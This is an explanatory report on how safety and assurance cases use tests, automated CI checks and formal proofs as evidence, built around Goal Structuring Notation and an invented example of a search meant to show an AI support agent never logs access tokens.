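# Evidence standards in safety cases: when a test, an automated check or a proof supports a claim

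## Safety cases, claims and the evidence they cite

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways, and AI developers have recently begun to draft them for their most capable models. A safety case makes one broad claim, such as that a plant is safe to operate. Narrower claims jointly support it, and still narrower claims support those, until each of the lowest claims rests on evidence a person can inspect, such as a test report, a calculation, an inspection record or a mathematical proof. If a test result does not settle the claim directly above it, every claim further up loses part of its support.

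An assurance case is the same kind of argument about any property of a system, so safety cases and security cases are both assurance cases. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), the main source for the notation described below, defines an assurance case as a "reasoned and compelling argument", supported by evidence, that a system will work as intended for a stated use in a stated environment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) applies nearly the same definition to AI, where the case is meant to show that running or releasing the system does not pose unacceptable risk. Under both definitions the claim holds for a stated use and setting, so a case for one factory or product does not automatically cover the next.

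### Where the practice came from, and who reads the result

Older methods of assurance relied on lists of required practices. Regulators drew these up from the lessons of accident investigations, and manufacturers documented that they had followed them. Modern guidelines concentrate more on what a manufacturer must achieve, but they too can leave the reasoning unstated. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) uses DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, as its main example. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software but gives no explicit rationale for why meeting them is enough. The record was good, and Rushby reported that nobody had yet traced a serious airliner incident to faulty software, as distinct from faulty requirements given to the programmers. But a good record is a guide mainly to systems that resemble the earlier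 ones. For a new kind of system, somebody has to write the reasoning down, and an assurance case is a way to do so.

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Car makers, healthcare organisations and the high-rise building sector, among others, adopted them later. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, set up a research agenda on safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

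In older industries, engineers start the safety case when development begins and keep it up to date until the system goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers have mostly treated it as a justification for release, put together after training from tests of the finished model. They compare this with aerospace, where a system is safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, rather than because the planes did not crash in tests, which are only one of several kinds of evidence.

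The team that builds a system normally writes its safety case, or at least supplies most of the content. The readers are other engineers, independent assessors and, in regulated industries, the authority that decides whether the system may operate. They usually know the system less well than the team does, which is one reason so much guidance on writing safety cases concerns steps that seem obvious to the team.

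Most readers of frontier AI safety cases still work for the developer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) should continue only if it has structured safety documentation, and calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news account by 卜, a member of another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, the training team has to respond, and the case then goes to senior leaders, each of whom can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can read the documentation, and auditors are to have enough access to check it. Outside readers have a weaker position. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that the UK has no legislative framework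 for frontier AI safety. Its list of ten gaps includes the lack of independent verification of safety claims and the absence of safety evidence before release.

### Goal Structuring Notation

A safety case can be written in ordinary prose, but reviewers must then work out the structure of the argument before they can judge it. Many authors therefore draw the argument as a diagram. Rushby describes two widely used notations: Claims-Argument-Evidence, from the British firm Adelard, and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York. They differ in their shapes and in the direction of their arrows. Users of the Adelard notation also tend to explain at length why each step holds, while GSN users rely more on the diagram's structure to convey the argument. GSN dates from the early 1990s and is now maintained by a working group of practitioners, academics and tool vendors, according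 to the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation* page. Version 3 of the group's standard appeared in May 2021.

The notation has six principal elements. The examples in the table follow the standard, which uses an industrial press as its main worked case.

| Element | Drawn as | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, which is either true or false | The press is acceptably safe to operate in a named plant |
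| Strategy | Parallelogram | A description of how lower goals support a higher one | Argument by addressing every identified operating hazard |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | Inspection report |
| Context | Rounded box | A reference or definition that fixes what the claim covers | The press design |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves without support | All credible hazards are known |
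| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for stating a goal or choosing a strategy | A recognised standard permits the approach |

Two kinds of link join the elements of the argument. SupportedBy, a line with a solid arrowhead, runs down from a goal to the goals, strategies or solutions beneath it, and from a strategy to goals. InContextOf, a line with a hollow arrowhead, connects a goal or strategy to a context, an assumption or a justification. No chain of links may loop back so that a goal supports itself. In the core notation, a solution cannot connect directly to a strategy, so evidence always sits beneath a particular claim. Context and assumptions apply to the element they are attached to and everything below it, whereas a justification applies only to the element it is attached to.

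The argument in the press example addresses each hazard separately, including the hazard that the drive machinery traps an operator's hands. The goal that the maker has sufficiently mitigated this hazard rests partly on a narrower goal, that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and belts. A goal about the adequacy of the design supports that one, and the inspection report is the evidence for it. A sibling goal, that the press will halt safely if somebody tampers with the cage, has no support yet, only a note that more explanation is required. GSN has a formal marker for claims left undeveloped.

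A solution points to an item of evidence and makes no claim about it, so the standard requires solutions to be noun phrases, such as "Inspection report". Any claim about the report's contents has to go into a goal, where a reader can dispute it. The Safety-Critical Systems Club recommends that the goal immediately above a solution state unambiguously what the evidence item itself shows, and calls such a goal an "evidence assertion". One of its examples cites a failure modes analysis, which is a systematic review of how parts can fail and what happens when they do. The goal above it reads "No catastrophic single failures have been identified". This is true if the analysts looked and found none. The claim that no such failures exist is stronger and needs more support than the analysis alone, such as some reason to think that the analysts were competent and looked everywhere that mattered.

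An author who draws a SupportedBy link from a goal to a solution asserts that the evidence is sufficient to establish that the goal is true. If the goal links to two solutions, the author asserts that the two together are sufficient. Core GSN has no weaker link for evidence that supports a goal without establishing it, so an author who has only a suggestive test result must find more evidence or write a weaker goal.

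This rule is demanding, but the same standard softens it elsewhere. Its guidance for reviewers describes assurance arguments as generally inductive, meaning that true premises make the conclusion probable but not certain. The standard defines the arrow in terms of truth but advises reviewers to read it in terms of adequate confidence, and gives them a short list of attributes to weigh. The notation alone does not specify how much evidence is needed to justify an arrow, so people using it in good faith can draw the same arrow and mean different things.

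Drawing an argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) does not make it true. The GSN standard states that the notation only documents what an author asserts, and that readers must decide for themselves whether the top claim has adequate support. Software can find a loop in the diagram or a goal with nothing under it, but it cannot tell from the diagram whether an inspector actually made a check the argument relies on, such as looking inside a cage.

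### Discharging a claim

A claim is discharged when the reader accepts the cited evidence as sufficient and no support that the claim needs is missing. The Safety-Critical Systems Club writes of "closing out" a claim, and uses "discharged" for assumptions that still need attention after an author has applied a reusable pattern of argument. The two expressions are treated as equivalent here. Drawing the arrow and discharging the claim are separate acts, often done by different people. An author can put a circle under a goal in a few seconds, and the goal can still be open a year later because nobody with reason to doubt it has accepted the evidence.

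The standard warns against ending the argument for a goal too early. In its example, the goal is that a plant meets a requirement for defence in depth, which means several layers of protection, so that the failure of one does not lead to an accident. The only solution under that goal is "Plant design". The design may well meet the requirement, but a reader cannot see how, because the author has skipped the reasoning that connects the drawings to the requirement. Adding intermediate goals fixes this. Elsewhere the standard restates the requirement as a claim that three independent protection systems are in place to shut the plant down when they detect an abnormal condition. A reader can check that claim against the drawings.

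Feakins and colleagues make a similar criticism of a published AI safety argument about cyber risk. Its claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. The objection would hold even if the evidence were excellent, because a reader would still have to guess how a finite set of results supports a claim of no risk at all.

### Kinds of evidence about software

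For software, the item in the circle is often the output of another program. A few terms need fixing, since everyday usage blurs them.

A test runs the system, or part of it, on chosen inputs and compares what happens with what should happen. A continuous integration (CI) job is a script that runs automatically when programmers change the code and reports pass or fail. A lexical check matches patterns in text, such as a forbidden word in the source files. Static analysis examines a program without running it to work out how it could behave, for example which variables could end up holding a password. Lexical checks have no model of the program's behaviour, so this report does not count them as static analysis, though some people consider them a crude form of it. A formal proof is a mathematical derivation, usually checked by computer, showing that a precisely stated property follows from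 a model of the program and a list of assumptions.

Tests, automated checks and proofs all produce evidence. That evidence is meant to support a system property, which is a statement about what the running system does for all inputs and conditions within the claim's scope.

The term "CI job" describes only how a check is run. The script may run ten thousand tests, a static analyser, a proof checker or a one-line text search, and the dashboard will show the same green tick for each. A reader therefore learns very little from a solution that reads "CI job: passed" until somebody looks at what the script does.

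### An access token and a text search

In an invented example, a company runs an AI support agent, a language model with ordinary program code around it, that answers customers' questions and can look up or change their orders. When a customer signs in, the company's systems issue an access token, a string of characters that the agent's software presents to other services to show that it is acting for that customer. Anyone who holds the token can do the same until it expires. The software also keeps logs of its activity, which engineers read when something goes wrong. Logs tend to last for months, and many people can often read them, so a token in a log is a credential that others could find and use. Strictly, this example belongs in a security case, but the argument has the same structure as one in a safety case.

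The company's case contains the following structure and nothing else:

- Goal G1: the support agent never writes a customer's access token to its logs.
- Solution Sn1: CI job that searches the source code for logging calls containing the word "token"; latest result, pass.
- Link: G1 is SupportedBy Sn1.

The diagram includes no strategy, no stated assumption, and no context specifying which version of the agent or which logs the goal covers. It is still valid GSN, because the notation permits a goal with one solution beneath it. By drawing the link, the author has asserted that a passing search is enough to establish G1.

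If the job works as intended, a pass establishes that the search found no logging call containing the word "token" in the files it read, in the version of the code it read. That would be a sound evidence assertion, and the author could write it as a goal directly above Sn1. G1 is about a running agent rather than text in files, and its "never" covers every conversation the agent will have while the claim is in force. If a programmer stores the token in a variable called "credential" and then logs that variable, G1 is false but the job still passes.

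The search is still useful. A likely source of this leak is a programmer who adds a line to print the token while debugging, and the job will catch many such lines before they reach a customer. It runs on every change and takes almost no effort. Most engineers would want to keep it, but they would disagree about whether it is enough to support G1 and, if it isn't, what would be.

No settled theory exists to decide the matter for them. Rushby, after surveying the candidates in 2015, concluded that there was no satisfactory or generally agreed way to assess inductive arguments. In practice people defend five standards:

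- A traceable pass is enough, on one view, when anyone can follow a recorded link from the claim to a named check and see that the check passed.
- Others leave the matter to a reviewer's judgement, so that a competent person reads the claim beside the evidence and decides whether the one supports the other.
- Those who ask for a measured failure rate want enough realistic trials to show, with a stated level of confidence, that the system fails less often than a stated limit.
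- Under the absence of reasonable doubt, authors and critics search for specific reasons why the claim might be false, and the claim stands only when no reason worth taking seriously is left unanswered.
- The strictest standard is formal proof, which requires a mathematical derivation of the claim from a model of the system and a list of explicit assumptions.

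## Counting a passing, traceable check as evidence

If a traceable pass is enough evidence, the company can close goal G1 of the support-agent case today, because it has a named check, a recorded link from G1 to that check, and a pass on the current version of the code.

The solution under G1 could instead be a memo from an engineer who read the source code in March and found no token in any logging call. The engineer may have been careful, and probably noticed things that no text search could. But nobody can repeat the reading exactly, it took a day or more, and by June programmers have changed the code several hundred times. A CI job avoids these problems. Anyone with access can run it again on the same code and should get the same result. It is quick enough to run on every change instead of once before release. An auditor who distrusts the company can read the script. Developers also know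 in advance what evidence they have to produce, and two auditors looking at the same record should agree on whether that evidence is there.

Airborne software has long followed this approach. Besides its 71 objectives, DO-178C lists the records a developer must keep to show that it met them. These include trace data, which link each requirement to its test cases, the test cases to test procedures, and the procedures to results, so an assessor can follow a requirement to a result on paper. A configuration index identifies the exact version of the software that the records describe. In *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance*, Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues grant that this approach tells everyone exactly which criteria to meet, but they object that the quality of compliance, and with it the confidence a reader should have in the system, is hard to judge.

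DO-178C only partly supports the view, however. It requires a trace, but its objectives also require somebody to review whether the test procedures are correct and to explain any discrepancy in the results. If a tool replaces a human check and nobody verifies its output, the developer must qualify the tool by producing separate evidence that it is reliable for that job.

### From the claim to the job

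The writer of the safety case first gives the claim a fixed identifier, here G1, so that the result of a CI job can be linked to it. A configuration file in the code repository defines the job and names the script it runs. When a programmer commits a change (saves a new version of the code), the CI service copies that version onto a machine and runs the script. The script returns an exit code, which is zero for success and any other number for failure. The service shows the result as a green tick or a red cross on the commit. A person or another script then records the result under G1 in the safety case.

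A reader has to be able to go back along the same path, from G1 to the lines of script that ran. "CI job: pass" is too little for that, because jobs change their names and contents while the case stays the same. A usable citation for the access-token check could look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Record for Sn1 | What the field prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim identifier | G1, the agent never writes a customer's access token to its logs | A result that supports nothing in particular |
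| Job and test names | Job `log-safety`, test `no-token-in-logging-calls` | Confusion with other tests in the same run |
| Code version | Repository `support-agent`, commit `7c41e9d` (full identifier in the stored record) | Use of a pass from older code |
| Configuration | Script and word list from the same commit; folder `src` searched, folder `vendor` left out | A silent change in what the job searches |
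| Tool versions | grep 3.11 on a fixed Ubuntu 24.04 machine image | A different result after a tool update |
| Result | Pass: 412 files read, 1,918 logging calls examined, 0 matches | A pass from a run that examined nothing |
| Date | 3 December 2026, 14:07 UTC | Doubt about which run this was |
| Output | SHA-256 hash of the complete job log, signed by the CI service; log kept in the company's archive | Later edits to the log |

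The configuration row shows that the job skips `vendor`, the folder where this company keeps third-party code. A reader who cares about G1 will want to know whether any of that code writes logs. They would not have thought to ask if the citation had read only "CI job: pass".

A hash is a short value computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash no longer matches the stored one. This only reveals changes made after the hash was stored, so a signature from the CI service also helps by tying the log to the machine that produced it. The company should also keep its own copy of the log. GitHub, a widely used platform for storing code and running CI jobs, archives data about checks after 400 days and deletes it ten days later, according to its *Status checks* documentation, so a safety case for a product with a ten-year life would outlast any links to that data.

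The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, which maintains the Goal Structuring Notation standard, wants a solution to cite the section of a document that supports the goal and to avoid citing whole documents where possible. When one report supports several goals, each solution should cite its own part. In the standard's example, the conclusions of a fault tree analysis support a claim about a failure rate, while the introduction to the same analysis supports a claim that the analysts followed a company standard. The group adds that a case need not cite hundreds of individual tests if a reference to "unit test results" would do.

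An author may attach any number of solutions to one goal, but if there are several, a reader cannot easily tell what each contributes. The working group suggests adding a layer of narrower goals, each with one solution. If the company later adds a test that signs in as a fake customer and inspects the logs, the author should give the search and the test separate goals, so that a reader can see which part of G1 loses support when one fails.

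### Evidence that has gone out of date

The working group notes that one reason an author may be unable to support a claim is that the evidence relates to a different version of the system. This is usually the case for software under daily development, because every commit creates a new version and earlier results were obtained on older ones, although most commits don't affect most claims. Repeating every check after each change would be safe but often impractical, particularly where the evidence comes from long simulations.

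A tool can narrow this down if it stores the files that went into each item of evidence and a hash of each file. After a change, it computes the hashes again, marks any evidence whose inputs differ, and follows the links upwards to find the claims that rest on that evidence. In the access-token case, an edit to a file in `src`, to the word list or to the script would make Sn1, G1 and every goal above them stale. The tool can trace only the dependencies that people or other tools have recorded, so an edit to the logging service's settings would not make them stale unless somebody had listed those settings as an input.

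The Evidential Tool Bus works this way. Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, applied it to an automated valet parking system, which takes over a car at a drop-off zone and parks it. The main safety requirement was that a moving car must not collide with pedestrians. They drew fragments of an argument in a GSN-like notation and rewrote them as rules in Datalog, a simple logic language. Under each rule, a goal holds if all its subgoals hold, and the lowest goals call the tools that produce evidence. When the bus executes the rules, it returns either the list of established claims or the step that failed. It stores the evidence files under hash identifiers.

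In their maintenance example, the requirements change. The bus reruns the four goals that depend directly on the requirements, including the top goal and the two that validate and formalise the requirements. Five others, including the goals for the planning and control components, depend on the requirements only through intermediate results, so the bus reruns them only if the first reruns produce a different result. Correcting a spelling mistake in a requirement might therefore require only the first four reruns.

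Sorokin and colleagues called their experience preliminary. They integrated one testing tool, OpenSBT, and left the other tools needed for a complete case to future work. People had to write and validate the rules by hand, which was manageable for a simple argument but would become harder with many more goals. They did not measure how much time the automation saved.

Varadarajan and colleagues connected ETB2, a version of the bus, to a pipeline that builds and tests software after each commit. They emulated a change that made the source code depend on a version of the logging library log4j with a known security weakness. ETB2 detected the changed files and reran a static analyser and then a security analysis. The new result invalidated a claim that the library leaks no resources. Another tool then generated a defeater, a specific reason to doubt the claim, and attached it to the claim in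 the assurance case. The claim lost its support and turned from green to red within one pass of the pipeline, whereas a dated report would not have changed. *Continuous safety & security evidence generation, curation and assurance case construction* (Shankar, Kim and colleagues, 2024) also demonstrates ETB2 on an industrial aviation workflow.

Two groups have done similar work with formal verification for robots. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (November 2025), Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues described a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear storage facility, slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops when it passes a higher one. They modelled the control software in RoboChart, a diagram language for robots, and used the checker FDR4 to show that the model of the safety controller is deterministic and never gets stuck.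 They also built a second model, with random events, for the checker PRISM to calculate figures such as the probability that the robot enters a forbidden zone.

Their plugin, PRISM2GSN, watches the files that list the properties PRISM should check. When an engineer saves one of these files, the plugin runs PRISM, extracts the results and writes a new GSN argument with one goal for each property. Each goal has the property as context and the PRISM result as the solution. Results from RoboChart and FDR4 still needed manual links, and the group had built only the design-time part of a framework that is also meant to cover operation and later changes. They describe the plugin as responding to changes in the property file. The model of the robot is in a separate file, so an engineer who edited only the model could apparently leave the old argument in place with the old results.

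*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) addresses more directly what triggers re-verification. Developers usually run formal verification outside the process that maintains the assurance case, and the case only cites the results. When the system evolves, nothing restarts the verification, so the claims and their evidence become inconsistent. In the York group's workflow, an engineer writes each requirement in a restricted, template-based form of English, and a generator turns it into a formal assertion. FDR, PRISM or the theorem prover Isabelle then checks the assertion against the RoboChart model, and an integrator adds the result to the assurance case as evidence. The group applied the workflow to an unscrewing robot, an underwater vehicle's safety monitor, a mail delivery robot and a high-voltage controller. A person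 must still express any changed requirement in the restricted English, but otherwise, according to Yan and colleagues, the case can update automatically. They suggest that a robot that adapts its own software could run such an update on each proposed adaptation and reject any for which the evidence fails.

### Open-source practice

Some open-source projects now keep their assurance arguments in the same repositories as their code. Codethink's *Trustable Software Framework* (2025) describes a model made up of statements, which express claims and expectations about the software, and artifacts, which support them. The framework is now an Eclipse project. According to the Eclipse Foundation's *Creation Review*, its tools check the integrity of the graph of statements, run scripts called validators on data associated with the evidence, and publish reports from a CI pipeline. Codethink announced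 in October 2025 that the certification company exida had assessed the framework positively against IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety.

The stated aim of the Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Trustable Software Framework (TSF)* is a structured argument for each release, with a confidence score for each top-level statement, so a passing check does not settle a claim on its own. A developer explained on an Eclipse Foundation mailing list that in CTRL, one project that uses the framework, both experts and validator scripts evaluate the statements. The project also monitors when evidence changes. In a sample *Trustable Compliance Report* from a template project, the statement that version control tracks all changes has a tick for "Item Reviewed", even though its score is 0.00 and its entry is "Missing". A reader could easily mistake the tick for approval of the evidence, although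 there was no evidence.

Eclipse S-CORE, a project that develops shared software for cars, has adopted the framework too. Its process description, *Trustable Software Framework*, tells projects to link evidence to the framework's assertions to calculate a score. The project's draft *GitHub Verification Report* lists eleven ways GitHub, the platform that produces much of the evidence, could malfunction. It rates several as relevant to safety, including a build or test on the wrong version of the code, a workflow that skips required checks, and a CI job that reports success although the test failed or never ran.

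### Green results that mean little

A job can show as passed because it did not run. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* confirms that a job skipped because of a condition in its configuration reports "Success". It does not block a merge (the step that adds a proposed change to the main code), even when the project requires the check. Similarly, if a job fails, GitHub skips any job that depends on it, and the skipped job might not block the merge. But if a whole workflow is skipped, for example because the change touched none of the listed folders, its checks stay "Pending" and the merge has to wait. A reader of a safety case could hardly tell which of these rules applied to a given tick.

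Other services treat skipped jobs differently. CircleCI had planned to report them to GitHub as successes, but announced in *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* that it would not report them at all, so that required checks must run and pass.

A job can also run and check nothing. pytest's *Exit codes* lists a separate code, 5, for a run in which this Python test tool collected no tests, so an empty run fails by default. Jest, a JavaScript test tool, has an option, `--passWithNoTests`, that lets an empty run pass, according to a Debian manual page. The search for "token" can also pass without checking anything. The standard search program, grep, returns 0 when it finds a match, 1 when it finds none, and 2 when it hits an error such as a missing folder. The job must fail on a match, so its script has to reverse the result, and a carelessly written script will treat both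 1 and 2 as a pass. If a programmer then renames `src`, the job will read no files and still pass every day. The number of files in the record would reveal this immediately.

Some configurations hide failures. Willison, in *Skipping a GitHub Actions step without failing*, recommends setting `continue-on-error: true` on a step that may fail without making the whole run fail. This is sensible for his example, downloading an earlier database, but on a test step it lets the run succeed even when tests fail. GitHub's default shell settings, described in *Workflow syntax*, can hide failures less visibly. If a job on Linux or macOS doesn't name a shell, GitHub runs its commands without the `pipefail` option. When a command then sends its test output to a second program, such as one that saves it to a file, the shell returns only the second program's exit code. If the file saves correctly, the step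 passes even when the tests fail. Naming `bash` as the shell turns `pipefail` on.

A passing check may also have run on different code from the code in use. GitHub requires checks to pass on the latest commit of a proposed change, so a pass on an earlier commit is not enough. But a developer can merge an up-to-date change locally and push the result without running the checks on the merge commit. The version customers use may also be older or newer than the one on the dashboard, so the record for Sn1 needs to include the commit, and the safety case needs to state which commit is in use. Anyone with write access to a repository can also set the state of any status check in it, although a project can require a given check to come from a particular application.

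S-CORE's draft relies on human review of proposed changes to catch wrong versions and wrong workflows, and on log analysis to catch false passes. It concludes that these measures are sufficient and that GitHub needs no qualification under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars. That seems optimistic about review, since a person reading a code change does not normally see which version a job checked out. A script can also easily detect most of these faults by rejecting any record in which the job did not run, the number of files or tests is zero, or the commit is not the one in service.

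### Whether the check bears on the claim

The main objection to this view is that the record for Sn1 shows only that a check ran and passed, even if the company does all this and every field is correct and current. No improvement to the record can show that the check bears on G1. Passing the check becomes weaker evidence for G1 if programmers or coding models write code with the aim of passing it.

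The valet parking study described above gives one example. Its testing tool, OpenSBT, searches simulations for situations in which the car behaves dangerously, so it outputs failing test inputs and recordings of what happened. The bus stores these as evidence for a goal about scenario-based testing, and this goal helps support the goal that the whole system is safe. The connecting code that Sorokin and colleagues print runs the tool, saves its output and adds the claim, however many failures the tool found. They describe a claim that the bus can establish as one "with sufficient evidence", but acknowledge that they did not prove the validity of individual claims, such as whether further failing tests exist. They propose adding confidence scores.

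The nuclear robot has a subtler mismatch. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe one PRISM property as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution mode. The formula beside it requires only that, with probability one, the robot at some point reaches a state where radiation is at the warning level and the controller is in Caution mode. A controller that ignored the first warning and reacted to the second would satisfy it. The plugin would still link the property, the result and the goal without error, and nothing in the trace would flag the mismatch.

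Defenders of automated evidence can reply that people should be spending their time on this kind of question. A reviewer who has to establish by hand which version a test ran on, and whether anyone has repeated it since, may never get to reading the formula. Automation takes over that work, leaving the reviewer to judge whether the check matches the claim. It can also reduce how often the reviewer has to make that judgment. Whether a search for "token" bears on G1 depends on the wording of G1, the script and a few facts about how the agent is built, and these change far less often than the code does. If the company tracks them as it tracks its other inputs, a reviewer can judge the match once and return to it only when one of them changes.

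The reply is a good argument for the tools, but it contradicts the claim that a traceable pass is enough, because it relies on a reviewer to decide whether the check was the right one. It also assumes that the reviewer will spend the saved time on that decision, but a page of green ticks may lead them to think nothing is left to decide.

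## Leaving sufficiency to a reviewer's judgement

Many safety engineers would leave it entirely to a person to decide whether a search for the word "token" bears on goal G1. In their view, evidence discharges a claim when competent reviewers, independent of the people who wrote the case, read the claim and the evidence together and judge the evidence sufficient against stated criteria. Engineers usually associate this view with the University of York, where Tim Kelly developed much of the review method now in the GSN standard.

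The method has four steps. The reviewer first identifies the claims, evidence and context, and second looks for structural faults such as circular arguments and goals with nothing beneath them. The third step is to check that the author has explained each part of the argument clearly enough to follow, and the fourth is to ask whether the premises are strong enough to support the conclusion. The Safety-Critical Systems Club advises stopping at any step that fails, because an argument can look weak only because the author explained it badly. Reviewers often have to extract the argument from the documents before they can start, which the Club likens to "industrial archaeology". Their comments then tend to concern presentation more than content.

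Even when a review goes well, an authority often will not confirm halfway through a project that a conclusion is acceptable. The Club therefore suggests that authors seek a "non-negative" response, meaning that the reviewers have seen no serious flaw so far.

### The goal directly above the evidence

The reviewer's work is easier if the goal directly above the solution is an evidence assertion, a claim about the evidence rather than the system. For Sn1, the text search, it could read: "The search found no logging call containing the word 'token' in the 412 files it read at commit `7c41e9d`." A reviewer can check this against the job's output in a few minutes, then consider separately whether it supports G1, the claim that the agent never writes a customer's access token to its logs. Assurance 2.0, a more recent method, similarly separates a measured claim from a useful one.

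The standard's "defence in depth" claim has no such goal between it and "Plant design". Adding such goals may be enough to complete that argument, if the plant does have independent protection systems. The token case has a similar gap between claim and evidence, but adding goals would not fill it, because Sn1 would still be a report about words in source files.

If the evidence falls short, the Club advises authors to look for more. If they find none, they should rewrite the claim so that the evidence covers it, then check every higher claim that relied on the stronger wording. The company could replace G1 with "No logging call in `src` contains the word 'token'". The search supports this well, but the new claim does little more than restate the evidence assertion, and people who rely on the case want to know whether the logs contain tokens. The Club also warns against claims that are true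 and easy to support but largely uninteresting, such as the claim that some hazards have been identified.

### Six attributes of sufficiency

For the last of the four steps, the standard lists six attributes that affect whether premises are sufficient for a conclusion. The table applies them to the search, assuming the search is the only support for G1.

| Attribute | What the reviewer asks | Result for the token search |
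|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the evidence cover the whole conclusion? | Fails: it covers logging calls that contain one word, in one folder |
| Dependency | Are separate items of evidence truly independent? | Does not arise with a single item |
| Definition | Is the scope of the claim and evidence neither too narrow nor too loose? | Fails: G1 names no version of the agent and no particular logs |
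| Directness | Does the evidence address the conclusion itself? | Fails: G1 is about logs, and the search reads source code |
| Relevance | Does the evidence concern this claim and this version of the system? | Passes in part, if the commit searched is the one in service |
| Robustness | Would the conclusion survive small changes in the evidence? | Fails: one renamed variable is enough to make G1 false |

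Dependency would matter if the company added a second search that used the same word list. The two passes would look like two pieces of support, but both searches would miss any word left off the list. The Club's example is two analyses that start from the same flawed model of the system.

A claim can be defined too narrowly as well as too loosely. "The system is safe on Tuesdays" might be easy to support, but nobody could approve a system for normal use on that basis. G1 is too loose, and the company can correct it by adding a context element that names the release and the log files.

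The Club's main example of indirect evidence is evidence about a process, such as how a team worked, used to support a claim about a product. The token search is more direct, since the source code largely determines what the surrounding software does. But a reviewer still has to infer the contents of the logs from the text of the code, and the case doesn't explain how.

On robustness, the Club notes that meeting a requirement by a wide margin is normally more reassuring than only just meeting it, but that a narrow pass on a pessimistic assessment may be more persuasive than a wide pass on an optimistic one. The company could make its search pessimistic by rejecting every logging call that prints anything except fixed text. Programmers would complain about false alarms, but a pass would be much stronger evidence than it is now.

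The search fails on four attributes, and some failures matter more than others. A sentence of context would fix the definition, and a stricter search would improve coverage and robustness. But no choice of search words would make the evidence direct, so a reviewer who took the attributes seriously would refuse to accept Sn1 alone as sufficient support for G1. The categories overlap, so one reviewer might call the renamed variable a fault of coverage while another might call the same flaw a fault of robustness.

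### Whether the evidence can be trusted

Evidence may suit a claim and still be unreliable. The Club borrows the idea of integrity from law, where a court may exclude forensic evidence, or give it less weight, if nobody can vouch for how it was collected and analysed. The standard suggests four things to examine:

- **Errors found.** Each mistake a reviewer finds in an item of evidence lowers confidence in the rest. The record for Sn1 contains no obvious errors. But if a reviewer counted 430 files in `src` where the record has 412, the number of logging calls would become doubtful too.
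- **Level of review.** Suitably competent and experienced people should have produced the evidence and reviewed it thoroughly. DO-178C requires independent review for the more critical airborne software. Sn1 fails here, because its record names nobody who has reviewed the script or the word list.
- **Competence.** For evidence made by hand, the experience of the people who made it counts. This would matter most for the engineer's memo about reading the code in March. For Sn1 it applies to whoever chose the search terms, and the record is silent about that person.
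- **Qualification of tools.** A tool that produces evidence needs some assurance of its own, and DO-178C distinguishes tools whose output becomes part of the product from tools with an ancillary role. The search is ancillary. Millions of people have used grep, but the company wrote the script around it, and Sn1 fails until somebody tests that script, for instance by planting a logging call that contains "token" and confirming that the job fails.

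The Club describes the competence of the people who produce evidence by hand as "backing evidence". The UK Civil Aviation Authority formally distinguished backing evidence from direct evidence in SW01, the software part of CAP 670, its safety requirements for air traffic services. Direct evidence, such as a test result, comes from the software's behaviour or from an activity that bears directly on the claim. Backing evidence shows that the direct evidence is credible and soundly based, for example by showing that the testers were competent and tested the delivered version.

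The distinction guards against the common mistake of offering backing evidence in place of direct evidence. The company could have the script reviewed, qualify it and sign its output within a week, and each step would add backing evidence. The report would then be highly trustworthy, but it would still cover only the text of the source code. To support G1 directly, the company would have to look at logs, for example after a session in which a tester signs in as a customer with a known token. Records of who ran the session and which version of the agent was used would be the backing evidence.

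### A separate argument about confidence

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues objected to the usual practice of putting all this material about reviewers, tools and versions in the same argument as the claims about the system. Writers tended to include anything that might bear on safety, which made arguments long and unfocused and their weaknesses easy to overlook. Charles Haddon-Cave had already raised many of these problems in his 2009 inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft.

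Hawkins and colleagues proposed two linked arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and how its design and operation deal with each hazard. The confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the safety argument. The two connect at assurance claim points, which appear as small named black squares on the links of the diagram. On a link between claims, the question is whether the lower claims suffice for the higher one. On a link to context, it is whether the context is right for this system, for example whether a list of hazards is the right one. On a link from a goal to a solution, it is whether the evidence is appropriate to the claim and free from flaws.

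Version 3 of the GSN standard includes and refines the device. A square on the link concerns whether the evidence or context is appropriate, while a square on the solution or context element itself concerns whether the cited document can be trusted. The standard's example is an invented insulin pump whose safety argument relies on design documentation. One doubt is that the word processor may have corrupted the document. The confidence argument addresses this doubt on the grounds that there are no field reports of such faults, and that testing the real pump would reveal an error in the document anyway. The point about testing is stronger because it limits the harm even if the document was corrupted.

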